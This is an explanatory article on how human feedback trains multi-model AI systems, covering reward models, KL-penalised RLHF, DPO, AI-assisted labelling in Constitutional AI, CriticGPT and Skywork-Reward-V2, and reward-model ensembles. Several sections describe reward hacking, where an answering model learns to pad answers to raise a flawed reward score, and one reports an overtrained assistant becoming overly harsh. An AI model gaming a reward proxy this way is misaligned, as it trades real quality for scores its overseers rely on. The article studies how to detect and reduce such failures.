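# How human feedback shapes the responses of AI systems built from several models

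## What does a system that combines several models with human feedback consist of?

A language model is a program that takes in a text (the prompt) and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Drawing one token after another produces a response. Many AI systems are *multi-model systems*, in which two or more models jointly determine the response a user receives. For example, one model may write the response while another scores it, and a further component may decide which model gets the question. *Human feedback* is any signal from a person about a response. It can be a choice between two answers, a rating, a written comment, a correction, or behaviour such as switching models halfway through a task.

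Human feedback has shaped chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the outputs that scored high. In RLHF, a model of human preferences assigns the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. The release of ChatGPT made the method famous. Developers now use it as one of several training stages, along with imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

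### The models inside ordinary RLHF

A user of this kind of chatbot may interact with only one model, but its training involved several. The pattern comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the team turned GPT-3, a model that predicts text, into an assistant named InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, comparing four to nine responses at a time. The team used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number as a score, which stands in for human judgement.

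In the final step, the imitating model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and the reward model, rather than a person, scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the imitating model a little at a time to raise its scores. The contractors later preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

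That final step needs at least four models, by the count in *Efficient RLHF* (2023).

| Model | Starting point | Changes in this step? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model (the "policy" or "actor" of technical papers) | The imitating model | Yes | Writes responses |
| Reference model | The same imitating model | No | Gives the probability that the starting version would have written the same response |
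| Reward model | A language model with a numerical output and training on human preferences | No | Scores each finished response |
| Value model (or "critic") | A copy of the reward model | Yes | Estimates the score that a response is heading for |

*HetRL* (2025) describes a round of training that begins with the answering model writing responses to a batch of prompts. The reference model, the reward model and the value model each process those responses, and the algorithm uses the results to update the answering model and the value model. The reward model gives one number for a whole response, which may be hundreds of tokens long, so the value model estimates the expected score at each point in the text. This lets the algorithm credit the tokens after which things went better than expected.

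Newer algorithms use fewer models. According to *AsyncFlow* (2025), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the value model and instead compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely, and the second has no effect. This saves computation but may make training less stable. Other designs use several reward models, which *WeChat-YATT* (2025) treats as an ordinary option. Several models that do the same job and pool their outputs form an *ensemble*.

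After training, developers often deploy only the answering model. The reward model still affects every response because it helped change the answering model's parameters.

### What people supply, and where it goes in

Rankings are only one form of feedback. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese, which a machine has translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A reader could score the translation. A professional could mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error, or simply correct both words. A score is easy for an algorithm to use but hard for a person to decide on, and it may not separate two outputs of similar quality. People find ranking easier, but a ranking doesn't show what was wrong with the lower-ranked output. A comment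 such as "misses the ethical concerns" does, but it is harder to turn into a number. Developers can also use signals that people didn't intend as feedback, such as votes on discussion sites, which are plentiful but noisy.

The main form of human feedback is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model can learn from this label what a good answer looks like. Because the two answers came from different models, the label is also evidence about which model to use for such questions.

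Feedback can enter a multi-model system at three places:

- **Training a model.** The feedback changes parameters, either in the answering model or in a reward model that then guides it. One person's judgement can affect responses to many other people, long afterwards.
- **Choosing between models or responses.** People's preferences can train a *router*, a component that picks which model handles a given input. They can also train a reward model that picks among finished responses. The answering models themselves stay as they were.
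- **Correcting a response in progress.** A user comments on a draft, the comment goes into the next prompt, and the model writes a new version. Fernandes and colleagues also describe systems with a feedback memory, which store a correction and add it to the prompt when a similar question comes up.

### From choices to scores

Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to choices, which people actually make. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

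P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model of how people choose. In this model, a person perceives each response's true score plus a random error, and chooses the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Disagreement between people, or between one person's judgements on two days, then counts as noise around a shared scale.

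Training uses people's choices to adjust the reward model's scores. For each preference pair, the model produces two scores, and the formula turns them into a probability for the choice the person made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Adjusting the parameters to lower the average penalty widens the score gaps that agree with people's choices and shrinks or reverses the others. A ranking of several responses can be split into pairs, so each ranking in the InstructGPT project yielded between 6 comparisons (for four responses) and 36 (for nine).

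Liu and colleagues point out that only the differences between a reward model's scores matter here. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 predict the same choices as scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a raw 2.0 from one reward model may not mean the same as a raw 2.0 from another, which matters when averaging them.

The shared scale is a more serious weakness. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. They also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of people in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening test. The plain formula treats a lasting conflict between groups the same way as carelessness, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring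 such differences can bias the scores.

### From scores to a changed answering model

Once the reward model exists, the obvious plan is to adjust the answering model until its average score is as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model learned from a limited set of examples and has blind spots. An answering model that drifts far enough from its starting point will find responses that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore subtracts a cost for drifting. The answering model π should maximise

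average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the frozen reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, and average it over the responses that the new model writes. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two models part. The number β sets how much each unit of drift costs, and the whole second term is the *KL penalty*.

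This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues state as follows:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gave to each response by a factor that grows with the response's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that only two responses are possible, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that they score 2.0 and 1.0 as before. With β = 1, the factors are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, so the better response gets a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. This matches the Bradley–Terry figure because the equal starting probabilities cancel, leaving the same formula. With β = 0.5, which penalizes drift from the reference model less, the factors become e⁴ = 54.6 and e² = 7.39, and the better response's probability rises to 0.88.

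The best policy still gives the worse response 27% of the time because the objective subtracts a KL penalty from the average score. With β = 1, leaving the model unchanged gives an average score of 1.5 and no penalty. Always giving the better response raises the average score to 2.0 but adds a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.31. The 73–27 mixture has an average score of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 1.62, which is the highest of any mixture.

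The optimum depends on the reference model as well as the scores. If the reference model had given the better response a probability of only 0.10, the optimum would raise it to 0.23 with β = 1 and to 0.45 with β = 0.5. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. This fits Lambert's observation that RLHF needs a strong model to begin with. Real systems cannot compute the optimum directly because there are too many possible responses to list, so PPO and GRPO approximate it from samples.

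*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) rearranges the solution to express the difference between two responses' scores in terms of how likely the answering model is to write each one, relative to the reference model. It puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which lets developers train the answering model directly on preference pairs. They still need the reference model, but not a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

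### Picking a response, and the risk in every proxy

A reward model is also useful after training has finished. In *best-of-n*, the system draws n responses to the user's prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If an answering model produces a good response 30% of the time, five independent draws will include at least one good response 83% of the time. How much the user benefits depends on how often the reward model scores a good response highest. The method doesn't change the answering model, but each answer takes roughly n times as much computation.

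A *judge model* is a language model that can do similar work by following written instructions to score or compare responses, giving its verdict in words. Its standard comes from those instructions and its own training, rather than from preference pairs as in a conventional reward model, so a developer can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. The two types now overlap. *WeChat-YATT* describes reward models that write out their score as text, sometimes after reasoning, and that can replace Bradley–Terry reward models in RLHF. Developers also use judge models to test finished systems by counting how often the judge prefers one system's answers to another's.

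Whatever supplies the score, it only stands in for human judgement. *Overoptimisation*, also known as reward hacking, means pushing the score up after real quality has stopped rising. If the people who labelled the pairs slightly preferred longer answers, the reward model will give some credit for length, and an answering model optimised hard enough will learn to pad. At first the score and the quality rise together because the improvements are real, but later only the padding raises the score. Best-of-n carries the same risk as training. Fernandes and colleagues report an experiment from 2022 that found similar levels of overoptimisation in both. The KL penalty reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues still list the exploitation of a flawed reward model among the main limits of PPO-based RLHF.

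### Four levels at which models combine

The models described so far have different jobs. A system can also combine several models that all produce answers. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts such systems into four levels by how much the models share, from sharing nothing to becoming a single model.

**Choosing between models.** A router might send a question about opening hours to a small, cheap model and one about inheritance tax to a model with legal training. It decides from the prompt alone. A *cascade* lets the small model answer first and passes the question to a larger one if the answer looks doubtful. The system can then judge by the first answer as well as the prompt, but hard questions need answers from two models. Both methods work even with commercial models whose internals are not accessible.

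Models can **exchange text**, so that one model's output becomes part of another's input. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of "debate" in which each model answers the question, then receives the others' answers with an instruction to improve its own. After a few rounds, one model condenses the final answers into a single response. A person can read every intermediate step, but a mistake in one model's text can spread to the rest.

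**Mixing next-token probabilities.** The models write one text together, token by token. Say the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". Model A gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.65 to 0.35, so the pair will probably write "Canberra", although B alone would more often have written "Sydney". A system can also subtract the probabilities of a model trained to be toxic, which steers the text away from toxicity. The models must share largely the same vocabulary of tokens so that their probabilities can be combined.

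**Merging weights.** Weights make up most of a model's parameters. The simplest merger averages each weight across the models, so a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another becomes 0.4. The result is a single model that costs the same to run as one of the originals. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library with 26 methods from all four levels, includes a more careful method called greedy soup, which starts with the best model, averages in one more at a time, and keeps each addition only if results on a set of test questions improve. Merging generally requires models with the same architecture, and it hides which model contributed what.

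Human feedback is optional at every level. Routers commonly learn from people's preferences, but many of the methods in the MoCo library use test scores to tune how the models are combined, and simple averaging needs no tuning.

### Equity and reliability

*Equity* concerns whether the quality of service, and influence over the system's behaviour, are fairly spread across groups of people. A system can fail at either one. Speakers of a minority dialect might get worse answers than other users, or they might get good answers but have no influence because every preference label came from somebody else. Influence over InstructGPT was narrow. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Feng and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that no single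 model can represent all of its users and that combinations of models, built by more kinds of people, could do better. Their claim needs separate testing.

*Reliability* means that the system's answers and scores are correct, consistent and stable under changes that should not matter. A model that gets a sum right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday is inconsistent. A judge model that picks answer A when it comes first and answer B when the order is reversed is unstable, and at least one of its choices must be wrong. In a multi-model system, reliability applies to each part as well as to the whole, because an excellent answering model is of little use if the router seldom picks it.

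A reward model can be reliable, in the sense of consistent, and still be unfair. If it lowers the score of every answer in a certain dialect by the same amount, it is entirely consistent, but best-of-n will then filter that dialect out of the system's responses.

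## Which judgements should people make, and which should models make?

A reward model can learn from labels supplied by language models as well as by people. To get a label from a language model, a developer asks it which of two responses is better, a practice known as *AI feedback*. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while model labels are cheap but carry the faults of the model that made them, so most large projects now use both.

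*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the time and money spent on human labels. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 a label, and a team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. A language model's label often costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a fully checked human one.

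Human labels are also noisy, as the disagreements among the InstructGPT contractors showed, but independent mistakes partly cancel out. If five people each label a pair correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it favours long answers, it will favour them across all five million pairs it labels. People share biases too, so this is a difference of degree.

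People and models can divide the work in several ways. People can write the rules and leave models to apply them, or they can label only the pairs where a human label is likely to help most. They can also make every decision themselves while a model points out flaws.

### People write the principles and models apply them

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the first approach, developed at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers started with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but had not learned to avoid harm, and trained a safer assistant in two stages.

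In the first stage, the team gave the model prompts intended to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The team then prompts the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and prompts it again to write a better one. In the new answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The team wrote 16 principles for these instructions, picked one at random for each revision, and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. They then trained a fresh model to imitate a mix of the revised answers and helpful answers to ordinary questions.

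In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, a principle and the two responses, marked A and B, and picked the less harmful one. The team used the probabilities it gave A and B as the label, not just its pick. If the feedback model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, training moves the reward model towards a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, at which the Bradley–Terry formula also gives A a probability of 0.8. Training on a plain label of "A" would keep widening the gap. The probability labels led to much better results.

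The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. People therefore supplied about 43% of the labels, but none of the labels about harm. Their views on harm affected the training only through the principles and a few worked examples in the prompts.

Crowdworkers compared an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harmlessness with one trained on human labels for both. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the first less harmful. The comparison was not entirely fair to the human labels. The workers who made them had chosen the less harmful response, which rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while the workers who later tested the assistants were told to prefer an explanation over an evasion when both were equally harmless. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better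 definition of a good answer. Model labels still make that definition easier to change, because a developer can rewrite a principle in minutes, whereas new human labels take months. Because the experiment kept human labels for helpfulness, it doesn't show how labelling by models alone would have performed.

One objection is that a few researchers' principles replace the judgements of many people. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles ad hoc and recommend that a wider group redevelop them. They also argue that any assistant follows some set of principles, and that people can read a short list but cannot make sense of tens of thousands of labels.

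Even when people write the principles, the feedback model decides what they mean in each case. In one study, the model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to harmful prompts, a case of overoptimisation. Rewriting the principles to discourage such reactions seemed to help.

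### Sending each pair to the labeller most likely to help

Constitutional AI divides the work by topic. A developer could instead decide for each pair of responses, predicting how much a human label would improve on a cheaper model label and spending the budget for human labels where the predicted improvement is largest. This requires estimating where the model is likely to be wrong.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea with a stronger model in place of the person. A fast reward model labels most pairs, and the rest go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict.

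The method depends on distinguishing two reasons for doubt about which response is better. If two birthday poems are equally good, people will disagree about them whatever the labeller chooses, and a second opinion adds little. A pair of mathematical proofs may be hard for a reward model to judge only because its training data contained few proofs, and in that case a stronger judge can help. The team therefore wanted to measure how unfamiliar a pair is to the reward model, rather than how close the two responses are in quality.

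An ordinary reward model does not supply one, and because its scores have no natural zero, one is hard to define. Xu and colleagues instead trained a model that reads both responses together and predicts the difference g between their scores. It also computes an uncertainty

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is the list of numbers by which the model represents the pair, Σ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs and λ is a constant. The product φᵀΣφ is small for a pair that resembles many training pairs and large for an unfamiliar one. The model divides g by u, which pulls its prediction towards an even split. With g = 2.0 and u = 1.4, for example, the predicted probability falls from 0.88 to 0.81. When u exceeds a threshold, the system ignores this prediction and asks the judge.

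The team tested the method on two collections of pairs with known answers. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while RM-Bench measures whether a reward model can ignore differences in style. The table shows the percentage of pairs labelled correctly.

| Test and share of pairs sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
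| RewardBench, 9.2% | 87.3 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the available improvement and took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 seconds for sending all of them.

The benefit shrank when the team used the labels to train an answering model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the judge labelled the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. When the judge labelled a similar number of randomly chosen pairs, the win rate was 28.5%. The differences are small, and models rather than people compared the answers.

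People did a small share of the labelling in this system. They labelled the 6,766 pairs used to train the reward model and none of the later pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people as a next step. Their results show that uncertainty is a useful guide to where a better labeller will help, but don't include a figure for how much a human labeller would help.

Any such scheme misses the reward model's confident mistakes, because those pairs never reach the better labeller. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that lowering uncertain scores helps only if the uncertainty estimate tracks what the reward model doesn't know. Xu and colleagues did find that accuracy fell as their uncertainty measure rose. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, the combined system reached only 65.3% accuracy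 when it sent 44.1% of all pairs to the judge, while the judge alone reached 78.9%. Many of the reward model's mistakes were on pairs whose uncertainty fell below the threshold for sending them to the judge.

Another option is to use labellers' past accuracy to choose which one judges each new pair of responses. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) records which of several reward models matched the known label on each pair, then trains a router to pick the model most likely to be right about a new pair. In principle, the router could also choose a person, though that would cost more.

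Figures from the Skywork project suggest that human labelling is most worthwhile for subjective questions. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling with labels that their annotators had verified. Language models alone matched the verified labels on 75% of objective pairs, which concern fact or correctness, and 63% of subjective pairs, which concern taste. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%, gains of 6 and 13 points. However, the verified labels came from the team's own annotators, and a different group might have judged the subjective pairs differently.

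### People decide while a model points out flaws

Some answers are too hard for a person to judge without help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. It receives a question and an answer, and comments on specific passages in the answer. In one example, a program is supposed to open files only inside a certain folder, but it checks only whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. CriticGPT commented that a user could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name.

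To train the critic, the team asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique identified it, which is much harder when the bugs are unknown. The team then used these ratings to train the critic with ordinary RLHF.

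In the assisted condition, contractors received a review form already filled in with the critic's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. People made every final decision, but they started from a model's draft. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example when writing critiques.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training examples that earlier raters had called flawless. The contractors were writing critiques rather than choosing between responses, so any benefit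 to preference labels is an inference.

McAleese and colleagues warn that bugs invented by a critic model could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 200 contain a serious error. Reviewers working alone find 100 of the errors and never reject a sound answer. With a critic they find 160, but the critic also reports a serious flaw in 80 of the sound answers. If the reviewers accept half of these false reports, they make 80 mistakes (40 missed errors and 40 rejected sound answers), compared with 100 without the critic. If they accept all of them, they make 120. Reviewers therefore make more mistakes with the critic than without it if they accept over three-quarters of its false reports.

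When a reviewer accepts a false report of an error in a sound answer, that judgement also enters the dataset as a human label, with no record of its source. The reward model then learns to give similar sound answers lower scores, and the answering model learns to avoid producing them.

There is some evidence that people don't simply accept a model's critiques. The OpenAI contractors often deleted the critic's comments, and the lower rate of invented bugs in the teams' critiques suggests that many of the comments they deleted were wrong. But the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library. Reviewers need the critic's help most when they lack such knowledge, which is also when they are least able to check its comments.

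In the later Skywork project, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label comparable sets of response pairs with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of reward-model tests. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised that average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes written by language models, including the qualities to look for, and 3.2 points under the full procedure, which also let them consult search engines and language models.

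The rules of that procedure were meant to keep annotators from deferring to language models. Annotators could not leave a decision to a model, had to check facts with a search engine, and remained responsible for the final judgement. Yet to save time, the team had language models mark many responses as correct or incorrect before the annotators read them. The better test scores suggest that this help corrected more mistakes than it caused, but they don't show how often annotators simply accepted the model's judgement. Giving some annotators deliberately false comments and counting how many labels changed would measure this directly.

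### Skywork-Reward-V2: from a small human core to millions of pairs

The full Skywork pipeline combines assisted human labels with many more labels from models. Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. These pairs already had labels of uneven quality, so the main task was to decide which labels to trust.

About one million pairs went through the first stage, which ran for eight rounds. People verified one set of labels, known as gold, and language models produced a larger set, known as silver. Each round had three steps:

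1. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, a program looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool. It took up to eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response. Otherwise it took 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right choice. A hesitant 0.6 led to four new pairs and a confident 0.9 to only one.
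3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples, and the team combined their verdicts.

Human labels thus exposed the reward model's weaknesses and gave the labelling models examples of how people had judged similar cases.

The second stage involved no people. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone and used it to check the public labels. The team kept a label if it agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs for training. For one experimental version, the team also reversed the labels of pairs from the 14 million it had rejected and added those pairs to the training data.

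When people checked a sample of these decisions, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. At those rates, a set of 26 million pairs would still contain more than three million labels that people would dispute.

The team reports that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or under 2%. The real share may be much lower. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, nine months of work comes to between 80,000 and 120,000 pairs, or less than 0.5%. Labelling all 26 million by hand at the faster pace would take about 170 years, so there is no all-human version to compare with.

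Models alone can do at least the first stage. In a test of the first round, filtering the new pairs with only language models raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gap grew over eight rounds. Training on the unchanged labels gave a final score of 72.2.

| Treatment of doubtful labels | Models alone | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 74.2 | 79.0 |
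| Removed, with some reversed and put back | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Reversing labels helped a great deal with human guidance but hardly at all without it. This may be because reversal helps only when the filter can distinguish wrong labels from unusual but correct ones, which the gold labels made easier.

The main objection to the pipeline is that it may miss minority preferences. Language models drafted a set of desired qualities and a guideline for each pair, and annotators followed these rather than their own preferences. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. This makes the labels more consistent, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection and add that a single reward model may not capture people's differences. They suggest personalised reward models as a remedy.

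It is also unclear how long the human advantage will last. The early rounds used language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team could not afford to run the fully automatic version with the strongest reasoning models of 2025. The team also pooled all the project's language models, including stronger ones added later, and used them directly as a judge. The pooled judge averaged 86.0 on seven tests, compared with 85.8 for the main reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. The pooled judge did better on questions with a correct answer, and the reward model did better on most of the tests that involve taste. A newer labelling model might therefore close much of the gap on mathematics and code, while human labels remain harder to replace on matters of taste.

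## Do several reward models judge better than one?

The pool of language models in the Skywork project scored only 0.2 points higher than the project's main reward model, so combining models does not by itself make labels much better. The stronger argument for using several reward models is that a gap between their scores could warn of overoptimisation. When one model overrates a response, others with different weaknesses might give it a lower score.

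How much protection this gives depends on how the developer combines the scores, and on whether the models' blind spots really differ.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules that later papers still use as points of comparison:

- **The mean** averages the models' scores. One model that badly overrates a response can still pull the average up.
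- **The minimum**, or worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest score. A bad response gets through only if every model overrates it, but a single model that wrongly gives a good response a low score can sink it.
- **The mean minus a multiple of the variance**, or uncertainty-weighted optimisation, lowers the average when the models disagree. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and a number λ sets how heavily it counts.

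Suppose three reward models score two responses. Response A is plain and correct, while response B contains confident-sounding padding that two of the models overrate.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0, 2.0, −0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.42 |

B has the higher mean score, but both cautious rules choose A. They would also have rejected B if it had been an unusual but excellent answer. The scores alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

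Combining scores also requires a common scale, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If two models have the same preferences but one scores everything ten points higher, taking the minimum will always ignore that model. In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compare ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. They add a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, and call this a crucial step that developers often overlook.

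### What ensembles prevent and what they miss

Measuring overoptimisation takes quality ratings for a very large number of responses, which are expensive to get from people. Coste and colleagues therefore used a 2023 design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. Coste's team used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, many of them with 44 million parameters. They optimised responses against the small models' scores and used the gold model to check whether quality was also rising.

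The team ran the experiment with the gold model's labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed at random, because human labellers disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels. They differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layers and in the order of the training data.

With best-of-n, the team drew up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With any of the three rules, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation in either condition, but the mean did with noisy labels. Gold scores have no natural zero, so the team's choice of zero affects the size of the percentage gains but not the ranking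 of the methods.

Ensembles gave less complete protection against overoptimisation when the team trained the answering model with PPO. The minimum and the variance rule both reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which also limited real improvement.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores rose by about 2.5 times when training used the mean, and by about 20% when it used the variance rule. This suggests that training on the mean produced responses that only some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four or five models did better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

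This was a favourable test because random label errors do not reward any particular kind of response. Human labellers tend to prefer long answers, and reward models trained on the same labels will all learn that preference. None of the rules can correct an error that all the models share. Suppose a padded answer deserves a score of 0, but three reward models give it 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean is 1.0, the minimum is 0.9, and the variance is so small that the variance rule also gives 1.0.

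*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, a less optimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues reached. Hahami and colleagues cite it for the point that an ensemble's members can fail in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest of the members' scores can work worse than averaging them when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

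Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so repeating it for each member is expensive. Coste and colleagues' five members were all copies of one pretrained model. But even separately pretrained members all learn from the same human labels, including any bias in them.

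### One formula behind the three rules

Developers had to choose among these rules and set λ largely by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues (2026) derived a single formula that contains all three rules.

Imagine an opponent who can shift weight among the reward models to make a response look as bad as possible, but must pay for each shift. Every model starts with the same weight. Call these starting weights p and the opponent's new weights Q. The pessimistic score r̃ is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

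r̃ = minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

The KL term is the same measure of drift as in RLHF, applied here to weights on reward models. A larger β makes each shift more expensive. The solution resembles the formula for the best answering model, with the sign of the score reversed:

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/β)]

E means the average under the starting weights, and C makes the new weights add up to one. To find what the opponent pays, take the logarithm of Q/p, which is −r/β − log C, then average it under Q and multiply by β:

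β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −(average of r under Q) − β · log C

Adding this cost to the average score cancels the average and leaves

r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

As β grows, the opponent moves less weight, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring model, and r̃ approaches the minimum. Between these extremes, r̃ can be written as a series that begins with the mean minus variance/(2β). The later terms depend on how lopsided the scores are and how far the extreme ones lie from the rest. Dropping those terms gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if the possible scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

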